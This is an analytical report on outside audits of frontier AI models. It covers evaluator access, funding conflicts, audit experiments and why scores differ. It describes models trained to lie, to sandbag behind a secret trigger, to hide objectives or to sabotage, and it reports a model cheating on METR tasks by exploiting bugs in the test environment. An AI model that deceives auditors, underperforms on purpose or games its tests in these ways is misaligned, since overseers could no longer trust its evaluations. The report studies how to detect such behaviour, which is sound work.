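Common rules on security could probably do more to make access uniform than common rules on any of the other causes. Hurel and colleagues suggest assessing an evaluator's security before it gets access. If all developers accepted the same assessment, an evaluator could demonstrate its precautions once instead of negotiating with each company. The cost would fall hardest on small groups. METR responded to its security incidents by hiring a security lead and buying more help from consultants, which an evaluator with a handful of staff may be unable to afford.

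### Release schedules and competition

Competition mainly limits the duration of audits, because a developer that delays a launch by a month for outside testing gives its rivals an extra month to compete. Evaluators with less time have to test less, as SecureBio did when it had four days to test Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Kokotajlo is not a neutral source, since he wants laws that require outside evaluations, but SecureBio's experience is consistent with his description.

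Some testing has no launch deadline. In May 2025, the UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, as part of what OpenAI describes as an ongoing collaboration not tied to any one launch. This arrangement works better for safeguards than for capabilities, because developers can reuse safeguards from one model to the next, while evaluators cannot measure a new model's capabilities until it exists.

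A binding minimum audit length would considerably weaken the competitive pressure to keep audits short. If every developer had to allow 20 business days, none would fall behind the others by waiting, although all might fall behind developers the rule doesn't cover. A voluntary minimum would do less, because a developer could gain time by ignoring it. Developers might also meet a longer minimum by handing over earlier checkpoints. The Frontier Model Forum considers open-ended assessments most valuable on models representative of what the public will use, so an evaluator could have more time but learn less about the released model.

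### Too few people and too little money

Many evaluators could not make full use of unlimited access. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its founder, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. In a forum post, Barnes explained that METR competes with developers for staff because it has to follow their increasingly complex safety arguments.

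Money has become easier to raise, at least for the best-known groups. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors, and CNBC puts total contributions to METR in 2024 at $13.6 million, based on METR's tax filing. Donors can spread a commitment over several years, so the $71 million is not directly comparable to one year's contributions.

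Vals AI, a commercial evaluator that tests models on industry tasks, announced a $40 million funding round the same month and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Smaller nonprofits have much less funding. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable donations, lists grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for work on whether models manipulate their users.

These shortages mostly limit scope and duration. A standard could require developers to supply enough computing power, which many evaluators now receive as a favour, but it could not increase the number of experienced researchers. Requiring a full audit of every model would leave fewer of them for each audit.

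### Who should pay the evaluators

Developers could easily pay for more evaluation, but paying their assessors creates a conflict of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. An AI assessor may likewise depend on repeat contracts, own shares in a developer or hope for a job there. These ties can make an assessor less critical even without outright fraud, and the paper cites research on financial auditing in which such incentives biased results in management's favour.

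Accenture's work at Anthropic raises the same concern. Anthropic pays for the embedded assessment directly, and Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies under a separate business relationship. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might wonder whether it would lose business after an unfavourable report.

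Developers have leverage over METR because they control access to their models, even though METR takes no payment from them and refuses donations from their employees. It relies on donors such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). METR has acknowledged that free use of models and access to unreleased ones give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also works in a research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff, and some people involved in one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees.

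There are reasonable arguments for letting developers pay their evaluators. Anthropic said it was funding Accenture because the work was important and urgent, and that in the long term it would prefer pooled or government money. OpenAI promises that payment never depends on the result, which removes the most direct financial pressure, though evaluators may still hope for another contract. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. A ban on all such ties could leave audits to people who do not understand the systems.

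A donor who fears AI might prefer alarming findings, just as a developer might prefer reassuring ones. According to Infobae, several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risks.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million in their 2025 estimate. A shared rule like this could stop developers from paying assessors directly, an arrangement whose main risk is less frank reports. But developers would keep their leverage over access unless the rules also guaranteed access.

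### Different risks and the case against uniform terms

Terms would still vary somewhat even if developers had no secrets and evaluators had plenty of money, because different tests need different experts and different versions of the model. When the US institute tested OpenAI's o1, specialists from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency helped with the hacking tests, while the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests, according to NIST. Evaluators also need a model with its safeguards off to test for dangerous capabilities, but one with them on to test the safeguards themselves.

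The Frontier Model Forum argues that the choice of assessment should depend on context because outside assessors do different jobs. Some confirm a developer's own results and may need detailed documents and a nearly identical model. Others apply their own methods and need more time with the model itself. Still others provide expertise the developer lacks, and their results may be for internal use only. The Forum also argues that the depth of an assessment should depend on the danger, and suggests that a targeted check of the developer's work may be enough for a model far below any worrying threshold.

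There is a strong case against uniform terms. Expert evaluators are scarce and do the most good on the most dangerous models, so a fixed programme would waste some of their time on routine checks. Each additional organisation with deep access gives attackers another target, and METR's incidents show that even a well-funded specialist makes mistakes. Evaluation methods are also immature, so a detailed standard written now could lock in weak tests. Variety also helps, because two evaluators who reach the same conclusion by different methods provide better evidence than one who runs the same test twice. Strict minimums could prevent useful work. If OpenAI had been obliged to offer SecureBio 20 business days or nothing, it might have released Astra without SecureBio's results.

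These are good reasons to vary the tests, the specialists and the version of the model. They are much weaker reasons for not reporting which version an evaluator used, or for letting a developer alone judge how dangerous its model is and therefore how closely outsiders examine it. The Forum acknowledges that results are hard to compare without technical standards, and wants common ways of conducting, documenting and reporting assessments. A standard could also vary with the question, so that everyone who tests hacking ability gets a version with safeguards off and everyone who tests safeguards gets the public version. Differences in risk also don't explain all the present variation. xAI and OpenAI both sell general-purpose models to the public, yet in the 2025 survey one reported at least five outside evaluators and the other none.

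## Experiments on how access, data and computing power affect audits

A developer gives up some secrecy and security when it grants evaluators deeper access, so it matters how much more the evaluators find as a result. Published audits don't show this, because nobody knows what the evaluators missed. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which they already know the right answer, often because they planted a fault in the model, and compared how well people or programs do with different kinds of access.

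*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the position that these experiments help to test. It argues that an evaluator who can only query a model has to guess which inputs matter, because nobody can try more than a tiny share of them. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With access to the weights, an evaluator can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, study the mechanism behind a behaviour, or retrain the model to see whether it has dangerous abilities it does not normally show. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access.

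Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treated black-box access as the minimum for an audit. They pointed out that answers to queries show how the system actually behaves, and that querying carries fewer risks than stronger access. Their position is compatible with the view that some audits need more than black-box access. They didn't specify when an evaluator needs more, but Cen later co-wrote the study that addresses this question most directly.

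### Measuring what each resource adds

In that study, Goyal and colleagues describe an evaluator's resources as a bundle, r, with three parts: access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and computing power. For each bundle, they train a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out the audit. The probe receives whatever the bundle allows it to see and produces an estimate, such as the probability that a reply is a lie. If S(d, r) is the score of probe design d with resources r, then

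P(r) = the best S(d, r) over all the designs they tried.

Someone might invent a better probe, so P(r) is a lower bound on what an evaluator could achieve with those resources.

A level curve joins all the bundles with the same P(r). If a curve joins a bundle with many queries and little access to one with few queries and deep access, an evaluator could trade queries for access without making the audit worse. If the curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit.

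The probe first receives only the model's answer, then also a measure of the model's confidence, and then the hidden layers (the stages of calculation inside the network), starting with the layer nearest the output.

| | Fairness | Manipulated responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How large is the gap between two groups in the average prediction? | Has the developer passed off the response to another input as the real one? | Did the model lie in its reply? |
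| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications to approve or reject. If it approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, its fairness gap is 0.15, and an estimate of 0.18 is off by 0.03. The mean absolute error is the average of these errors, so lower is better. AUROC measures how well a probe separates lies from honest replies. It is the chance that the probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

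### Fairness and manipulated responses

Data and computing power affected fairness audits more than access did. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while deeper access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Auditors can measure it from the outputs alone, but it is hard to estimate the averages from a small sample.

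Access mattered most for detecting manipulated responses. For example, when an evaluator asks about one loan applicant, the developer might return the model's response to a similar applicant who got the opposite decision. A probe given only the decision scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the model's confidence raised the score by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains more information about which applicant the model actually processed. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

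The size of these gains depends on how Goyal and colleagues designed the deception. They chose substitute inputs on which the model was about as confident as on the real ones. In a variant, they used the nearest input with the opposite prediction. The model was unsure about those inputs, so a probe that saw its confidence could detect the manipulation almost perfectly. An evaluator may therefore need much more access to catch a careful developer than a careless one. The simulated developer also handed over the model's genuine internal activity for the substitute input. A real developer might falsify that too, although this would be harder than changing a single answer.

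### Lies, and the price of a hidden layer

The third task used transcripts in which a user asked whether a simple statement was true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city". A separate instruction told the model either to be truthful or to deceive the user. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and normally got that statement right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

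Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and access to each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without access to hidden layers but only about 0.06 with it. Using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The next table compares three bundles, using the largest probes. The scores are averages over 64 runs. They are better for comparing bundles than the published level curves, which show the best of the 64 runs and so partly reflect luck. "No hidden layers" means that the probe's inputs were the reply and a summary of the probabilities the model had given to the reply's words.

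| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

On Gemma, the probe did almost equally well with either of the first two bundles, so a developer that did not want to reveal a hidden layer could supply 30 times as many transcripts instead. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers were about as useful as 180 with one. On Llama and Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts could not make up for the missing layer. A rule that allowed this substitution because it works on Gemma would therefore make an audit of Qwen much weaker, with a score of 0.884 instead of 0.983.

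These scores fell sharply when the researchers tested the same probes on unfamiliar kinds of lie. In one, a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question; in another, it picks a different multiple-choice answer from the one it would normally give; and in a third, it misdescribes its own character. With all the hidden layers and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on unfamiliar ones.

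More access sometimes made the results worse. On the multiple-choice lies, Llama's score fell from 0.57 with word probabilities to 0.49 with all the hidden layers, and Mistral's fell from 0.56 to 0.47, which is no better than guessing. But when Qwen falsely denied knowing an answer, full access raised the score from 0.63 to 0.87. More data also had mixed effects. For probes that saw hidden layers, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 lowered the score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028 on average.

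Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. The model had read the instruction to deceive, so a probe could have scored well by detecting traces of that instruction in the hidden layers instead of the lie. In a real audit, evaluators rarely know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to how such a probe would perform.

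### Finding a hidden objective

Unlike a probe, which tests for something researchers have already chosen, an auditing game also requires investigators to work out what is wrong. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in 2025, giving a model a hidden objective and having four teams investigate it blind (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*). Three teams, all with access to the weights and training data, uncovered the objective. The fourth, which according to Goyal and colleagues had only the model's ordinary programming interface, did not.

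This result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it does not show which kind of access helped, because all three successful teams had both the weights and the training data. Auditors can search training data for signs of an objective without access to the weights. Only one team was restricted to the interface, so differences in skill or luck could also explain the result.

Later work automated the investigators, so a game can be repeated many times. Anthropic built three AI agents for this kind of auditing and reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) that they uncovered hidden goals in testing. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated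 every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time.

With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was entirely black-box, raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued each one as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The same method without the helper did no better than chat, so the improvement came from trying more varied inputs.

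White-box tools helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. One technique, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%.

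Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without improving the agent's final answer. The agent sometimes used the tool too little, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. A human specialist might therefore learn more from white-box tools than this agent did.

The success of black-box tools in this experiment also depends on a broad definition of "black-box". *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) likewise counts a method as black-box if it only feeds text in and reads text out, even if it needs functions that standard interfaces lack. In one such method, the model continues a half-written user message, and the continuation may reveal something the model has learned to hide in its own replies. An evaluator with only a chat window could use neither this method nor AuditBench's best tool. Developers could provide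 the functions that both need without revealing any weights.

### Finding deliberate underperformance

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and FAR.AI tested whether investigators could catch models that hide their abilities, known as sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. Including innocent models is an important addition because the hidden-objective game had none, so it did not penalise investigators who suspected everything.

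A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It could read transcripts, try different prompts, and use probes on the models' internal activity, but it could not retrain the models. It classified only one of the five correctly. It strongly suspected all three innocent models and wrote that the only model fit to deploy was Cedar, which was a sandbagger. Cedar had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked ordinary. The probes correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the team was not confident enough to rely on them.

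The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer from a test restored its full performance on that test. This allowed the team to identify Cedar as a sandbagger and helped it clear one model that wasn't sandbagging. But the team also withdrew its correct verdict on the other sandbagger, Oak, so it finished with two correct verdicts out of five.

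The team might have done much better with more time. It never retrained Oak on the hacking test where Oak underperformed, and it never retrained one of the innocent models. Taylor and colleagues later concluded that doing so would probably have corrected both verdicts, giving the team four correct verdicts out of five. However, a jump in performance after retraining would not prove sandbagging, because retraining also improved some innocent models. Comparing the two phases is also an imperfect test of access, because the team gained extra time along with the right to retrain.

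Models that do not try to hide their sabotage are easier to catch. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company openly. A person working with an automated agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. This is reassuring about crude sabotage, but provides little evidence about whether the methods would catch a model that has learned to conceal it.

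### Which claims about access hold up

The strongest support for Casper and colleagues' argument comes from retraining, which revealed abilities in the sandbagging game that prompting had missed. A developer can allow retraining without handing over the weights, under an arrangement Casper and colleagues describe in which an evaluator can run any procedure on a model but cannot copy it.

The experiments give weaker support to Goyal and colleagues' case for studying a model's internals. Access to hidden layers helped greatly in detecting familiar lies but helped much less reliably with unfamiliar ones, and white-box tools gave the agent in AuditBench little help. Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim in which white-box deception probes only slightly outperformed black-box ones.

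Casper and colleagues' warning that black-box results depend on the evaluator's choice of inputs is well supported, though AuditBench shows that a black-box evaluator can partly overcome this by trying more varied inputs. Casper and colleagues' recommendation that evaluators disclose their access also looks sound, because on Qwen, a lie detector's failure to find lies is much stronger evidence if the detector used a hidden layer than if it used only the replies.

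### From experiments to real audits

The fairness and manipulation results come from networks with five inputs and three small hidden layers, so they may not apply to language models. Model size may also affect lie detection. *Caught in the Act* (2025) reports that white-box probes for deception were less than 70% accurate on models with under 3 billion parameters, but 80% to 90% accurate on models with 7 or 14 billion. Experiments on small models might therefore underestimate how well such probes work on frontier models. But a more capable model may also be better at hiding what it is doing, which could make its lies harder to detect.

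A planted fault can be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. It was hardly better than chat on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. In the sandbagging game, the red team trained underperformance directly into the models, so the blue team had no written reasoning that might have revealed a plan to underperform. But Taylor and colleagues warn that retraining may work less well on a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals.

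Researchers also need replies already labelled as lies or honest answers to train and score a probe, and an evaluator examining an unreleased model does not have them. The evaluator could train a probe on lies that the model tells on instruction, but the results on unfamiliar lies show how badly such a probe can fail. In a real audit, nobody could detect that failure by calculating the AUROC, because that requires labelled replies too.

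The scores are lower bounds, and the researchers improved on one of them. Their best probe on Mistral scored 0.964 using a compressed version of one hidden layer, but a simple statistical model that read the full layer scored 0.994.

The black-box scores probably underestimate what a competent evaluator could detect by even more. The probe's input was a compressed count of the words in each reply, with no outside source for checking facts such as whether Bishkek is a city. A person with an encyclopedia would catch most of those lies without access to the model's hidden layers. Access to internals is likely to be more valuable for lies that outsiders cannot check, such as a model's false claim that it does not know something.

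Goyal and colleagues also define computing power narrowly, as the size of the probe, which never exceeds 200,000 parameters. Real evaluators need computing power mainly to run the models, as METR's investigators did when they studied the Hugging Face attack. The finding that larger probes rarely help detect lies is therefore no reason to give evaluators less free use of models. In AuditBench, the improvement from 35.5% to 58.0% came from running a helper model and collecting many more replies.

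Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. Their results support this, but the exchange rates varied too much across four language models for a regulator to adopt any of them as a general rule. Goyal and colleagues suggest that researchers could measure the value of a longer audit in the same way. This would be useful because, in the sandbagging game, the blue team was allowed to use the method that would probably have exposed Oak but ran out of time.

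## Why evaluations of the same model give different results

Two evaluators with the same access to a model can still publish very different scores for it. They may treat cheating by the model differently, use different harnesses or test different checkpoints. They may also run too few tests to tell a real difference from luck.

### Three ways to count cheating

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a human would need, not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve predicts 50% success. A strong model completes most of the shorter tasks, so its estimate depends heavily on a few long ones.

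METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely because METR used three ways of counting the runs in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended.

| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
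| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. In the second row, its upper end is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR trusted none of these estimates. Counting cheating runs as failures gives the model no credit for tasks it might have solved without cheating. Excluding those runs removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating runs as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do, and produces an estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Even the 11.3-hour estimate depends on METR having caught the cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as a success.

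Neither more access nor a shared scoring rule would have settled this. METR's access was already unusually broad. METR also believes that the harness prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could apply METR's scoring rule and still get a different number.

The scoring rule also affects comparisons between models. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR's first estimate for the earlier GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, and it fell to about 6 after human reviewers discounted successes that came from cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate with cheating discounted is 11.3 hours, nearly twice GPT-5.4's revised estimate, but comparing it with the unreviewed 13 hours would make the newer model seem weaker.

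### Two harnesses on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra on the same semi-private set of games.

In the lower-scoring run, Astra used ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the higher-scoring run, it used the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. The runs also used different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

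| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, scores from the two harnesses differed by 36 points, so the difference in effort explains almost none of the headline gap. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort.

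OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in blaming the test for the low score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

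ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score because the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Comparing scores across harnesses can mislead. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

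An evaluator testing whether a model could help an attacker should use the strongest realistic harness, because a capable attacker would. OpenAI recommends this for claims about capability, but recommends a fixed harness or set of harnesses for comparing models. It suggests its own Codex as one possible common harness for coding tasks. Using Codex would test every model under the same conditions, but those conditions might suit OpenAI's models better than a competitor's.

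Results also depend on how many tokens a model may use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimates time horizons for hacking tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the resulting estimates understate what models can do. But without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that UK AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. It allows up to 100 million tokens for its larger simulated attacks, and OpenAI reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens on these attacks improved performance by up to 59%.

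### Three successes in ten, then six

One of those simulated attacks is The Last Ones, in which a model has to take over a company's network in 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute later received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished it in 6 of 10.

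The success rate doubled, but ten attempts are too few to measure either rate precisely. A common way to show the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed success rate p in n attempts, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, this gives (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 31% to 83%.

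The two intervals overlap widely, but overlap alone does not show whether the difference could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test checks this directly. If the two checkpoints were equally good, all 167,960 ways of choosing the 9 successes from the 20 attempts would be equally likely. In 62,120 of them, the successes split between the checkpoints at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. The probability of such a split is about 0.37, far above the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

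These runs alone do not establish whether the newer checkpoint was better, because the data fit both no improvement and a large one. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, UK AISI would need almost 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with this test. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take nearly 5 billion tokens per checkpoint.

UK AISI also had other evidence of improvement. In a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, the first checkpoint never succeeded and the newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If the first also had ten attempts, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.21, so this evidence is weak too. The institute could learn more from the same attempts by comparing how many steps each checkpoint completed. In The Last Ones, the first checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and counting only completed attacks treats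 a run that stops at step 31 the same as one that stops at step 5.

The small number of attempts also makes rankings less certain. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so its comparison with the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint has the same p-value of 0.37. Both Anthropic checkpoints had the public name "Claude Mythos Preview", so readers cannot tell from the name alone which one an evaluator tested.

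### When several institutes run the same tests

Government institutes have studied these problems together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

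The network held its first two joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third joint exercise, which tested agents. Every member except the United States took part. The participants cared more about testing methods than about the models, which they identified only by letters.

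| | Fraud and data leaks | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Models tested | A (larger, closed weights) and B (smaller, open weights) | E and F (both openly released) |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 119, from two public benchmarks |
| Who ran the main tests | Singapore | United Kingdom, the EU's AI Office and Australia |
| Attempts at each task | One | Ten |

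In the fraud and data-leak tests, agents used simulated tools for tasks such as transferring money or sending messages. Some requests were harmful, while others were innocent but involved sensitive data or text containing malicious instructions. People from the participating institutes marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and two other models also judged the attempts.

Depending on the language, one judge model disagreed with the human verdict on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Model A's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% across languages. If an institute relied only on a judge model, its grading errors could be as large as the differences between languages it wanted to measure.

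The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, humans marked it as a fail for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. But both judges were stricter than the humans in Mandarin Chinese, so an evaluator cannot correct for leniency with one fixed adjustment.

Human annotators also disagreed, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. In hard cases, some chose pass or fail, while others more readily marked the task as impossible to assess. The Canadian team reports Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, and the French team reports it as 60%. This could be because the teams treated unassessable tasks differently. With 89 passes, Model A would score 57.1% on 156 tasks, but 60% if a team excluded eight of them. The difference may have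 another cause, but this choice alone could move a published result by three points.

A weaker agent can get a better safety score. On tasks involving sensitive information, Model B's safety score was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the models were worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, since they also failed more often to use their tools. It expected safety in Farsi to fall as the models improved. Translation also caused some failures, such as when a name in the task no longer matched the name in the tool.

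Singapore ran the main fraud and data-leak tests for all the institutes. This kept conditions consistent, but the tests cannot show how much results would vary if each institute ran them itself.

For the hacking tests, the three bodies ran the same baseline to check that their set-ups were consistent, then each changed some of the settings. The choice of benchmark affected success most, while rewording the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Seah and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, reduced Model E's success but not Model F's. Model E's average score on one benchmark fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. Other settings probably protected Model F by restricting it to likelier words, so the same temperature did not create the same conditions for both models. The report's list of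 key findings accidentally swaps the two models, which could lead a reader to adjust the wrong one.

Faulty tasks also affected the scores. One prompt called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. These problems do not excuse every failure, because the agents could still have solved the tasks in other ways. But an evaluator that excluded the affected tasks would report a higher success rate than one that kept them.

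Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes for these models, whereas Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in UK AISI's simulated attacks. A limit that is high enough for one model and test can therefore be far too low for another. Seah and colleagues recommend trying several limits on a comparable model before the full evaluation, checking that agents have what they need for every task, and agreeing in advance on what counts as a pass in ambiguous cases.

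At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members and outside experts reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations, according to NIST. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) then jointly evaluated how agents expose sensitive data during ordinary use. They again noted that automated and human verdicts may be inconsistent because opinions differ about a task and its context.

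### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal alignment tests on the other's public models, whereas the institutes used common tests. Both companies relaxed some of the external filters on their models so that the tests could run.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI (2025) compared the same six models using its own tests.

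Anthropic tested Claude with extended reasoning turned off, while OpenAI left it on in most tests. This difference could change the results in an unexpected direction, because OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 did worse on tests for scheming with reasoning than without it. Two reports on Claude Opus 4 could therefore give different results even if both companies had measured it correctly.

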